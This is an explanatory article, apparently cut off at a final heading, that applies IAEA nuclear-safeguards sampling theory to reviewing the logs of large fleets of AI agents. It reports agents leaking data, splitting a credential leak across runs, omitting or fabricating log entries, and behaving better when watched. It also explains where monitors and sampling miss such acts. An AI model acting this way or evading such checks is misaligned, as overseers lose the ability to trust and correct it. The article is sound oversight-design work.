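# Sampling plans for checking large fleets of AI agents, drawn from nuclear safeguards

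## What do nuclear inspectors and organisations with thousands of AI agents have in common?

A sampling plan is a rule for checking a large collection of items by examining only some of them. It sets how many to examine, how to choose them and what result should start an investigation. Nuclear inspectors depend on such plans because they cannot measure every container in every plant. Since the 1960s, inspectors and the mathematicians advising them have developed a theory of how to design these plans, including how to allow for an operator who is hiding something. Organisations that run large numbers of AI agents now have a similar problem. The agents produce more records than people can read, a few may show something seriously wrong, and someone has to decide how many to check.

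### What the inspectors verify

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and other checks, together called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in these states' peaceful activities and are meant to detect diversion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 defines diversion, for these states, as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The definition does not require secrecy, but inspection planners have to assume it because a state that diverts material has good reason to hide it.

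The operator of a nuclear facility declares a list of its items and the amount of material in each, and inspectors compare that list with what is in the plant. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982, Part F, volume 3), inspectors can pick items at random from the list, find them, and check the operator's calculations against the source data. They can then test the items. A test can be as crude as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is roughly right, or it can use an instrument that shows whether the uranium inside has about the right enrichment.

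A small example in the manual shows why it isn't enough to check that the books add up. A facility begins a period with 1,000 units of material, receives 500, ships out 800 (including waste) and ends with 700. The material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, which here is zero. Now suppose someone removes 100 units after the inspectors have verified the opening stock, leaving only 600 at the end.

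- If the operator records the true 600, the balance shows 100 units missing, and the books alone give the diversion away.
- If the operator writes down 700, the balance is zero again. Only a comparison of the list with the actual containers can reveal the missing 100.
- If the operator overstates shipments by 20 and closing stock by 30, the balance shows 50 units missing and the comparison with the containers shows the other 50.

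In each case the two discrepancies add up to 100. But the example assumes that inspectors check every item and measure it perfectly. In practice, their instruments have errors and they see only part of the stock, so they have to reason from a sample, using probabilities.

A sample drawn from a list also cannot reveal material that the operator left off the list and never presented for inspection. For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA therefore has separate objectives for detecting diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The sampling theory applies mainly to the first, where inspectors check what an operator has declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained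 in peaceful activities. For 61 others with the same kinds of agreement, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed.

The IAEA aims to provide credible assurance rather than certainty, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. It expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect, but regards the level of deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify. A planner can, however, calculate the probability of detection.

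### How the theory grew

The IAEA's first safeguards procedures, which its Board of Governors approved in January 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the material in them, and small research facilities. By 1968 the Board had extended the system to larger reactors and to the plants that reprocess spent fuel, convert material and fabricate new fuel. In 1971 it approved the model for agreements under the NPT, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. This wider coverage made the statistical problem much bigger. Fuel plants handle material in bulk, as powders, liquids and large numbers of similar containers, and inspectors have to measure it as well as count it.

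Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the development of the mathematics of inspection into three periods. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers studied how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They relied on game theory, treating the inspected party as a player who may choose to cheat, and gave less thought to uncertain measurements. The NPT then led researchers to study material accountancy, which involves drawing up balances like the one above, and their models had to include statistical decision theory as well. From 1985, they worked on problems raised by new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by what many saw as failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea.

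The IAEA put the statistics into a manual for practical use. The first volume appeared in 1977 and was slightly revised in 1979. The first two volumes gave step-by-step recipes, which the IAEA later criticised for creating little understanding of the procedures or the assumptions behind them. The third volume, from March 1982, was largely the work of J. L. Jaech of Exxon Nuclear and Rudolf Avenhaus, who later co-wrote the history of inspection games. It replaced the recipes with formulas and the reasons for them. That makes it the most useful of the three for anyone applying the methods outside a nuclear plant, where some of the assumptions may fail.

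### Agents, logs and the people who read them

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that takes an instruction and works through a series of steps with little or no help. It may search for information, edit files, run code or make a payment. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that among the tools agents use, the share that can directly change files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

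A *run* is one task, from instruction to finish, and each run leaves a log. A full log could record every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with other agents. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients, and argue that keeping and processing all of this data would cost too much to be practical. The data is also held by several companies that do not share it. They advise organisations to log less, at a level of detail that is still useful. The log a reviewer sees therefore usually records only part of what happened, and it may contain little or no evidence of a *violation*, which is a run in which the agent did something the rules forbid.

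An organisation might have 5,000 agents that complete 1,000,000 runs a week, or 200 runs per agent. (These and all later figures for this fleet are invented.) If a person needed ten minutes to read the log of one run, reading every log would take about 167,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 4,000 people.

Usually a *monitor*, which is another AI model or a simpler program, goes through the agents' logs and flags the suspicious ones, and human *reviewers* examine what it has flagged. Larger systems stack several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, which are small detectors that work on a model's internal activity. The later stages are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Stacking can save a great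 deal of money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the example of Anthropic, whose filters for model outputs that break its policies at one stage added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small part that the light check flags.

The work of human reviewers is harder to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. In their bank example, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

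Under this arrangement, the monitor's flags determine which runs a person sees, whereas nuclear inspectors choose containers at random. A reviewer who reads only flagged runs will learn how often the monitor was wrong to flag, but nothing about the violations it let through. Finding those requires reading runs that the monitor passed, and a random sample of them would allow an estimate of how many violations there are. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating its monitors. Computer network operators facing too much traffic also turned to random sampling, recording, say, one packet of data in every 1,000. But they cannot tell from a rate chosen to keep the volume down how likely the sample is to contain what they are worried about. Safeguards planners instead start from the chance of detection they want and calculate how many items to check.

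### What practitioners have not settled

There is no agreed standard for any of this yet. The fullest survey of the difficulties is a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a NIST consortium, respectively. (The total given in the report is over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The six kinds cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable,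 how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

A sampling plan has to answer several of the unanswered questions. Participants asked how often to monitor, whether time or events should determine this, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. They asked how to balance automated and human checks, and whether effort should increase with risk, as Srikumar and Nguyen argue it should. They also wanted thresholds for how far a system may drift from its normal performance before someone steps in, and said it is often unclear what should happen once a monitor finds an anomaly.

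Other reported problems make the sampling itself harder. An agent given exactly the same task twice may do different things, so one good run does not guarantee another. This is a reason to count runs as well as agents. Logs from systems spread over many machines are often fragmented, so an organisation may lack the complete list of items that a nuclear inspector would start from. Reliable labels for measuring whether a monitor is right are often late, expensive or missing. Some models may also behave better when their input suggests that they are being watched.

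Rao and colleagues catalogue what practitioners found difficult, but they do not measure how well any monitor works. They worked from notes, not recordings, and covered papers only up to June 2025, so newer methods are absent. They also suggest that people working on AI may be overlooking useful research on monitoring from other fields, a point that bears directly on nuclear safeguards.

### The two ways to be wrong

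Any checking plan can miss something that is there or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In the IAEA manual, the planner sets the probability of each error in advance. The probability of a miss, β, is the chance that inspectors find nothing when a specified amount of material, the goal amount, is gone. The probability of a false alarm, α, is the chance that they claim a detection when no material is gone. For a given amount of evidence, reducing one usually increases the other.

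Suppose that 100 of the invented fleet's 1,000,000 weekly runs are violations, and that the monitor flags 80 of them along with 1% of the other runs. The monitor then misses 20 violations, and reviewers receive about 10,000 false flags, which at ten minutes each would keep 42 people busy full time. The organisation could make the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags only 0.1% of the runs that aren't violations. That would reduce the false flags to about 1,000, enough work for four people, but the monitor might then catch only 50 of the 100 violations.

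These are errors about single runs. The plan as a whole can also fail, because the sample may miss the runs that contain violations. If reviewers read a random 1% of a week's runs and only one run contains a violation, there is a 99% chance that they don't read that run, however good they are at spotting violations. Safeguards texts distinguish between these two levels of error, and so do the terms in the table below.

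The analogy in the table is loosest on who inspects whom. The IAEA is independent of the operators it inspects, while a company that runs agents usually reads its own logs. Outside checks would bring the company closer to the nuclear case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how well the company oversees its agents and describes its plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. It is also less clear who is being inspected, since it may be the agent itself or the team that deployed it. A violation may be unintentional, but so may a defect in a nuclear inventory, which can be an honest mistake in the records.

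| Nuclear safeguards | Fleet of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Item, such as a container | Run, with its log |
| Declared inventory | The organisation's record of all runs |
| Defect: an item that does not match its record | Violation: a run in which the agent broke a rule |
| Stratum: a group of similar items with its own sample size | A group of similar runs or agents with its own sample size |
| Goal amount (M): the quantity of material whose loss the plan must detect | The smallest total harm that the plan must detect |
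| Test of an item, such as tipping or an instrument reading | A monitor's or reviewer's check of a log |
| Identification probability: the chance that a test recognises a defect | Recall: the chance that a check recognises a violation |
| Detection probability (1 − β) | The chance of finding at least one violation once harm has reached M |
| False-alarm probability (α) | The chance that a test raises an alarm when nothing is wrong |
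| Inspector | Monitors and reviewers, or an outside evaluator |
| Inspected party: the operator or the state | The agent, or the team that deployed it |

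## What should be counted, and how much harm must a plan be able to detect?

Suppose the managers of a fleet of agents want a 90% chance of catching serious misconduct. Before they can work out how many logs their reviewers should read, they have to make the same three decisions as nuclear planners: what counts as one item, which items make up the population, and how large the goal amount, M, should be.

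*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant. The operator's list includes 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The goal amount, M, is 75 kg. One cylinder holds less than that, so a diverter has to tamper with at least two. In general, the minimum number of defects is M divided by the content of one item, rounded up.

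If inspectors pick cylinders at random and always recognise a tampered one, they need to check 342 of the 500 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two. If the goal amount were 60 kg or less, the diverter would need only one cylinder, and the inspectors would have to check 450. The diverter could also take a little from many cylinders, which makes each defect harder to measure. Planners therefore calculate the chance of detection for every number of cylinders from two to 500, and plan for the lowest chance.

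### The significant quantity

For the IAEA, M is usually one *significant quantity*. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in conversion and manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

| Material | One significant quantity | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
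|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

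The time limits in the last column, from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, determine how often inspectors return. They depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for material in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the estimated conversion time for the most dangerous materials. The IAEA can allow more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

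These limits apply to an abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a significant quantity in a short time. A diverter could also remove it in small amounts over a whole accounting period, and the IAEA has a separate goal for detecting that. A fleet's goal amount also needs a time period, because 100 small thefts in a week are a different problem from 100 in a year.

### Is eight kilograms too much?

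The IAEA still uses values for plutonium and high-enriched uranium that it traced to a 1967 United Nations document. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) called these values "technically indefensible". They pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb produced a 20-kiloton explosion with 6.1 kg of plutonium, and estimated that 3 kg in the same design would still have produced 1 kiloton. In 1951 the United States got about 1 kiloton from a test with 1 to 2 kg. Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut the values roughly eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium.

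To show what the change would mean, they imagined a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment. The operator can measure this residue only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to one significant quantity, and the IAEA would start to worry that a diversion could be hidden within it. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out much sooner.

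The IAEA replied in September 1994 that it had reviewed the values repeatedly and found too little reason to change them. Its reviews had considered the mass and type of material, access to weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. It added that its inspections have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kg. This is true, but the chance falls as the amount gets smaller.

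The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, was more candid in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cochran and Paine reprint. He acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high. He said that member states set the figures and preferred them partly because lower values could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency spent on inspections. Some weapons experts did defend the old figures. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorist groups could build a bomb with so little material.

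The argument has changed little since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The critics seem to be right about the physics, at least for a state with competent designers, and cost is a large part of why the value stays at 8 kg. An organisation that sets a goal amount for its agents will also be tempted to choose the harm it can afford to look for. It would do better to write down the harm it cannot accept before working out the cost of detecting it.

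### Agent, run, action or outcome

Nuclear material often comes in containers, which inspectors can count as items. Someone planning checks on agents has to choose what to count from at least four options: the agent, the run, a single action within a run (such as one use of a tool), and a change the run makes in an outside system, such as a payment or a sent message.

An example from *SafetyDrift* (2026) shows why the choice matters. An agent reads an internal document that contains credentials, such as passwords, and then sends an email. Each action is safe on its own, but together they leak data. Suppose the run has 20 actions and the agent completes 200 runs a week. Suppose also that the agent could leak the passwords across two runs, by copying them into a shared file in one and emailing the file in the other.

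| Item | What a reviewer examines | Leak within one run | Leak split between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One use of a tool | Missed, because each step looks normal | Missed |
| Run | The log of one task | Found, if the reviewer connects the two steps | Probably missed, because each log holds half the story |
| Agent | All 200 logs from the week | Found, but only after about 33 hours of reading | Found, if the reviewer connects the two runs |
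| Outside change | The email that was sent | Found, if the mail system kept the contents | Found, if the mail system kept the file |

If the organisation samples 1% of all actions at random, the chance that the sample includes both steps is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1% of runs instead raises the chance that a reviewer sees them together to 1 in 100.

Sometimes an organisation cannot sample whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based partly on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. The company sampled single calls because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions, so it could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. The sample also over-represented deployments that make many calls. In any fleet sampled this way, a coding run with 200 actions supplies, on average, 20 times as many sampled actions as a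 simple lookup with 10. Sampling single actions does little harm in a survey of what agents do, but it is a poor way to look for leaks like the one above.

Outside changes exist even if the agent's log is wrong, but they don't reveal failed attempts, and the damage may be permanent by the time they appear. When labelling runs, *StepSafe* (2026) marks both the action at which the agent first becomes unsafe and the action, possibly a later one, that irreversibly changes something outside or otherwise causes the harm. It counts an attempt as unsafe, but does not fault an agent for receiving a malicious request that it refuses. Both rules suit a sampling plan's definition of a violation.

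The run is the best item to count for most purposes, because it is usually the smallest unit that contains the whole sequence of steps in a task, and a person can read it in minutes. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of how well auditors find agents' own mistakes, labels each run safe or unsafe and then lists the risky steps. A sampling plan can likewise count a run with five risky steps as one violation and keep the details for the investigation.

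Reviewers can miss a violation even when the log is complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared two screens on which reviewers approved or rejected agents' actions. Reviewers wrongly approved 22 of 80 violations that built up over several actions when they used the screen designed to show consequences, and 29 of 80 when they used the other. When a violation depended on a link between several steps, they wrongly approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Violations that span several runs need an additional check, such as comparing a week's payments by supplier.

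### Harms that add up, and harms that need only one event

Some harms are small in each run and serious only in total. Suppose agents send 100,000 invoices a week, a fault makes some of them $2 too high, and the organisation wants to detect a total overcharge of $10,000. To reach that total, the fault must affect at least 5,000 invoices, or 5%. A reviewer who checks 100 random invoices against the price list then has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. Sampling works well here because it takes many violations for the harm to reach the goal amount.

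For leaked credentials, the goal amount is a single event, because one leak may be enough for an attacker to enter a system. Reading 1% of the logs gives a 1% chance of finding that leak. For a 90% chance, reviewers would have to read 900,000 of the fleet's 1,000,000 logs, which would take 150,000 hours a week at ten minutes per log. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for finding a single leak, though it can still reveal a fault that leaks credentials repeatedly.

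For such harms the organisation needs measures that cover every run. It can keep credentials away from agents that don't need them, scan every outgoing message, or require approval before any irreversible action. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, a fleet taking 20 million actions a week would take 160,000 irreversible ones, too many for people to check but easy for a program.

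### Runs that are missing from the register

A sample of runs, like a sample of containers, cannot reveal items missing from the list it is drawn from. Safeguards texts therefore distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in some states, the IAEA began a programme to verify both correctness and completeness. For a fleet, the list is a register of all runs, and it can be incomplete in at least two ways.

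Employees may run agents that the organisation doesn't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that proposals for making agents visible, such as identifiers and activity logs, assume that the agents cooperate by carrying an identifier or running on infrastructure that logs them. An agent that an employee writes and runs on a laptop does neither. Even checking every agent on the register would miss it. The organisation has to search for such agents separately, for example with security software that looks for them on employees' computers.

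Registered agents may also leave actions out of their logs. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so later changes can be detected. A hash chain doesn't reveal an action that was never logged, because no entry has been altered and every fingerprint still matches. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

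A completeness check therefore has to start from records that the agents and their software don't control. Reviewers can sample payments from the bank's records, code changes from the repository or model calls from the provider's bill, and trace each one back to a registered run. If the bank lists 300 payments from the agents' accounts that match no registered run, a clean sample of the register provides no evidence about them.

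Reviewers will sometimes draw a registered run and find that its log is missing. They shouldn't substitute another run, because an agent or team with something to hide could then avoid detection by losing logs. The IAEA lists denial of access and significant departures from agreed record-keeping among the possible anomalies its inspectors have to resolve. Reviewers should likewise treat a missing log as a possible anomaly until someone explains it.

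### The invented fleet in points

For the fleet of 5,000 agents, the item is the run, and the population is the 1,000,000 runs on the register in one week. The organisation sorts these runs by what the agent is permitted to do. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, supports this kind of grouping. It includes questions about whether an agent can only read or also write, and how far the damage could spread.

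One point is the harm from a typical bad code change, such as a broken internal tool that takes an engineer a day to repair. A violation in a read-only run could do 0.1 points of harm, and one in a run with access to payments or production (the live systems that customers use) could do 20 points. The goal amount is 100 points in a week.

| Group of runs | Runs a week | Possible harm per run | Fewest violations that reach 100 points | Share of the group |
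|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 900,000 | 0.1 points | 1,000 | 0.11% |
| Code-changing | 90,000 | 1 point | 100 | 0.11% |
| Payment or production access | 10,000 | 20 points | 5 | 0.05% |

The harm can come from several groups at once. Two violations in payment runs, 40 in code-changing runs and 200 in read-only runs also add up to 100 points. Nuclear planners face the same problem. In the enrichment plant that Bevill and colleagues studied, a diverter's best option was to take about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, where 59.8 kg could come from a single 60 kg cylinder. The chance of detecting this was 11.2%.

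Another simplification, which the IAEA also makes, is to give every run in a group the same weight. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) explains that the IAEA assumes every item in a stratum holds the average amount of material. If the real amounts vary, a diverter who empties the fullest containers needs fewer of them than the plan assumes. Similarly, if some payment runs could do 50 points of harm instead of 20, two of them would reach the goal amount instead of five. The organisation could put the riskiest runs in a group of their own, or limit how much an agent can pay out in one run so that the weight of 20 stays realistic.

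The weights and the goal amount are judgements, not measurements. Existing risk scores can't replace them. Anthropic had its model Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10, but it treats the ratings as comparisons rather than precise measurements, so they can't be added together. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 on average, and building hidden ways to steal access keys scored 6.0. Adding these scores would make two bug fixes worse than one such theft, which nobody would accept. Points of harm do have to add up, so the organisation must be willing to say that 20 bad code changes are as serious as one bad payment run. Someone else might reasonably give the payment run 10 or 40 points, which would change the fewest violations that reach the goal to 10 or 3. It is worth calculating the plan with several sets of weights and choosing one set before anyone sees the results of the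 checks.

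## How many runs must be checked to find at least one violation?

Let d be the smallest number of violations that reaches the goal amount. The sample must be large enough to very probably include at least one violation if there are d of them.

Statisticians call this attribute sampling, because each check only establishes whether an item has a certain attribute. The IAEA gives the example of a seal, which either shows signs of tampering or does not. A run likewise either contains a violation or doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a reviewer who opens a log never misses a violation in it. (Real reviewers do, and allowing for that makes the samples larger.)

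The IAEA manual (1982) counts a single bad item as a detection because this rule keeps the number of checks as low as possible. An inspector who required two or three bad items would need a larger sample for the same chance of detection.

### The chance of drawing no violations

Suppose two of ten runs contain violations and a reviewer reads three at random. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten, and 56 of them contain only the eight runs without violations. The reviewer therefore has a 56/120, or 47%, chance of finding nothing and a 53% chance of finding at least one violation.

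Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N runs, d violations and n checks, the general formula is:

chance of finding none = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula. It applies when reviewers never read the same run twice and every possible set of n runs is equally likely.

The same result follows from asking how each violation escapes. Seven of the ten runs are outside the sample, so one of the violations escapes with probability 7/10. If it does, six of the other nine runs are outside the sample, and the other violation escapes with probability 6/9. Multiplying the two gives 47% again. In general there is one factor for each violation:

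chance of finding none = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − d + 1))

### The IAEA's approximation

It is awkward to solve that product for n. But if d is small compared with N, the denominators are nearly equal, and a planner can replace all of them with N. The chance of finding none is then about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the planner will accept, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

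n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

For nuclear material, d is M/x, the goal amount divided by the average amount in one item. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start from the same formula and then add more sensitive measurements.

The approximation is conservative because it overstates the chance of a miss. Most of the true denominators are smaller than N, so replacing them with N makes the factors too large. In the ten-run example it gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, instead of 47%. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to show that sample sizes from the formula always reach the required chance of detection, as long as d is a whole number.

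The error grows when a large share of the items is defective. Suppose 10 of 20 containers are defective and an inspector checks eight. The approximation gives a 0.6% chance of missing all the defective ones (β), but the exact figure is 0.04%. The IAEA manual warns planners about this error when they use the formula in reverse, to calculate β for a sample size they have already chosen. It also notes that a sample of N − d + 1 items is always large enough, because only N − d items are good.

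The manual offers a closer approximation as well, which replaces the denominators with their average instead of with N:

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, published in the journal of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, Krieger and Burr compared sample sizes from the IAEA's simpler formula with those from the exact formula. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact size was the same or up to three items smaller. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive, as they can be when a laboratory has to analyse each one. For a fleet of agents, reading three extra logs takes half an hour.

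### The manual's two examples

In the manual's first example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each, and the goal is to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter who empties containers needs 1,500/20 = 75 of them. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05:

n = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, so 470 containers

The exact formula gives 469. Checking fewer than 4% of the containers is enough here because the diverter has to tamper with 75.

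The other example is a store of 360 containers of mixed plutonium and uranium oxide, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium. The goal is 8 kg, so M/x is 21.33:

n = 360 × (1 − 0.05^(0.375/8)) = 47.16, so 48 containers

That rounds up to 22 defective containers. With d = 22, the formula gives 46 checks and the exact calculation gives 45. Leaving the fraction in only adds a few checks here.

In other cases, a fractional number of defects can make the sample too small. The US Department of Energy states its goals for nuclear inventories as defect rates. For the most sensitive category of material, a sample must give 95% confidence of detecting a defect rate of 3%. In a store of 78 items, 3% is 2.34 defects. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* shows that putting 2.34 into the exact formula gives a sample of 56. It instead treats the store as having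 a 66% chance of two defects and a 34% chance of three, which raises the sample to 58. Even 58 checks give 95% confidence only on average, because inspectors need 61 if there are exactly two defects. A planner should therefore round down a fraction that comes from a rate, to at least one, but can safely round up a fraction that comes from M/x, since the diverter cannot reach the goal with fewer items.

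Both of the manual's examples also use the average content for every container. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) covers how planners could adjust their samples when contents vary. In the plant with 12,000 containers, suppose the average is still 20 kg but 50 containers hold 30 kg. Emptying those 50 yields the full 1,500 kg. The 470 checks would then have an 86% chance of finding a defect, instead of 95%.

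### One million runs

The table applies the formula to the invented fleet's 1,000,000 weekly runs, treated as one group, for a 95% chance of detection. Reading time is again ten minutes per log.

| Violations in the week | Runs to check | Share of all runs | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,992 | 0.3% | 500 hours |
| 100 | 29,514 | 3% | 4,900 hours |
| 10 | 258,866 | 26% | 43,100 hours |
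| 1 | 950,000 | 95% | 158,300 hours |

The number of violations matters so much because each one gives reviewers another chance to find a violation. If they read a random 3% of the runs, they have a 97% chance of missing any particular violation. But if there are 100 violations, the chance of missing them all is only about 5%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

When violations are numerous, a rule of thumb for a 95% chance of finding at least one is to check n ≈ 3N/d runs, where N is the total number of runs and d is the number with violations. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Under this rule, halving the number of violations doubles the number of checks. The result is about 16% too high for ten violations and useless for one, where the rule gives three million checks for a million runs.

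Raising the chance of detection adds fewer checks than planning for fewer violations. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. With 100 violations in the fleet, these require 2,229, 6,908 and 22,763 checks. Going from 90% to 99% would roughly double the number of checks, to 45,008. Keeping the probability at 95% but planning for ten violations instead of 100 would multiply the number of checks by almost nine.

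A diverter can exploit this by stealing from as few items as possible. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each holding 2 kg of plutonium in 96 thin rods, or pins. A thief who wants 8 kg could take one pin from each of 384 assemblies, or all the pins from four. If every check recognised any missing pin, the formula would require 15 checks for a 90% chance of detecting the first scheme, but 1,095 for the second. Their own plan for the pond, which divides the work among three instruments, covers 1,094 assemblies. They estimate that the measurements would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which they call unrealistic.

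A limit on what an agent can pay out in one run also affects d. If the organisation halves the limit, someone stealing through the agents needs twice as many runs to take the same total, and reviewers need to read only about half as many logs.

Five violations in payment runs are enough to reach the fleet's goal amount. If reviewers sampled every kind of run at the same rate, they would have to read about 451,000 logs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Most of these logs would come from read-only runs that can do little damage, which is a reason to sample different kinds of run at different rates.

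### Why "review 10%" is not a detection goal

Managers often find it easier to set a percentage than a goal amount. For the invented fleet, reviewing 10% would mean reading 100,000 logs a week. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 10% if there is only one, 65% if there are ten and 95% if there are 29. If there are 1,000, detection is almost certain, but reading 3,000 logs would be enough for a 95% chance. Someone who sets a 10% rate is in effect planning for about 29 violations, without considering whether that is the right number to plan for.

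Checking a fixed percentage of runs can be sensible if the percentage is calculated. Dividing the IAEA's formula by N gives a sampling rate of 1 − β^(1/d), which doesn't depend on the total number of runs. If 100 violations would do unacceptable harm, the organisation should read about 3% of its runs, whether it has one million or two million.

Plant inspectors face the same problem with imported goods. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for these inspections, gives the chance of finding a pest when inspectors check 2% of a shipment and 10% of its units are infested. The chance is 19% in a shipment of 100 units (two inspected), 88% in one of 1,000 (20 inspected) and 99.8% in one of 3,000 (60 inspected). A sample of 25 to 29 units would give about a 95% chance for all three.

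The sample barely grows in that last case because the goal is a fixed rate of infestation, and at a fixed rate, larger shipments contain more infested units to find. Wendelberger found the same pattern with the Department of Energy's 3% goal. A population of 100 items needs 63 checks, but 99 are enough for any population between 15,000 and 10 million.

An organisation whose harms add up from run to run has to base its sample on the number of violations it wants to limit, rather than on a percentage of runs. Reviewers of the fleet could read 99 logs in about two working days and truthfully report a 95% chance of finding a violation if 3% of runs contain one. But 3% of the fleet's runs is 30,000 a week. If only 100 of the week's runs contained a violation, the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including one. The International Plant Protection Convention similarly warns that a 1% infestation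 means ten infested units in a shipment of 1,000 but 100 in a shipment of 10,000, so an authority that wants to limit the number of infested units has to base its sample on that number.

### The draw has to be random

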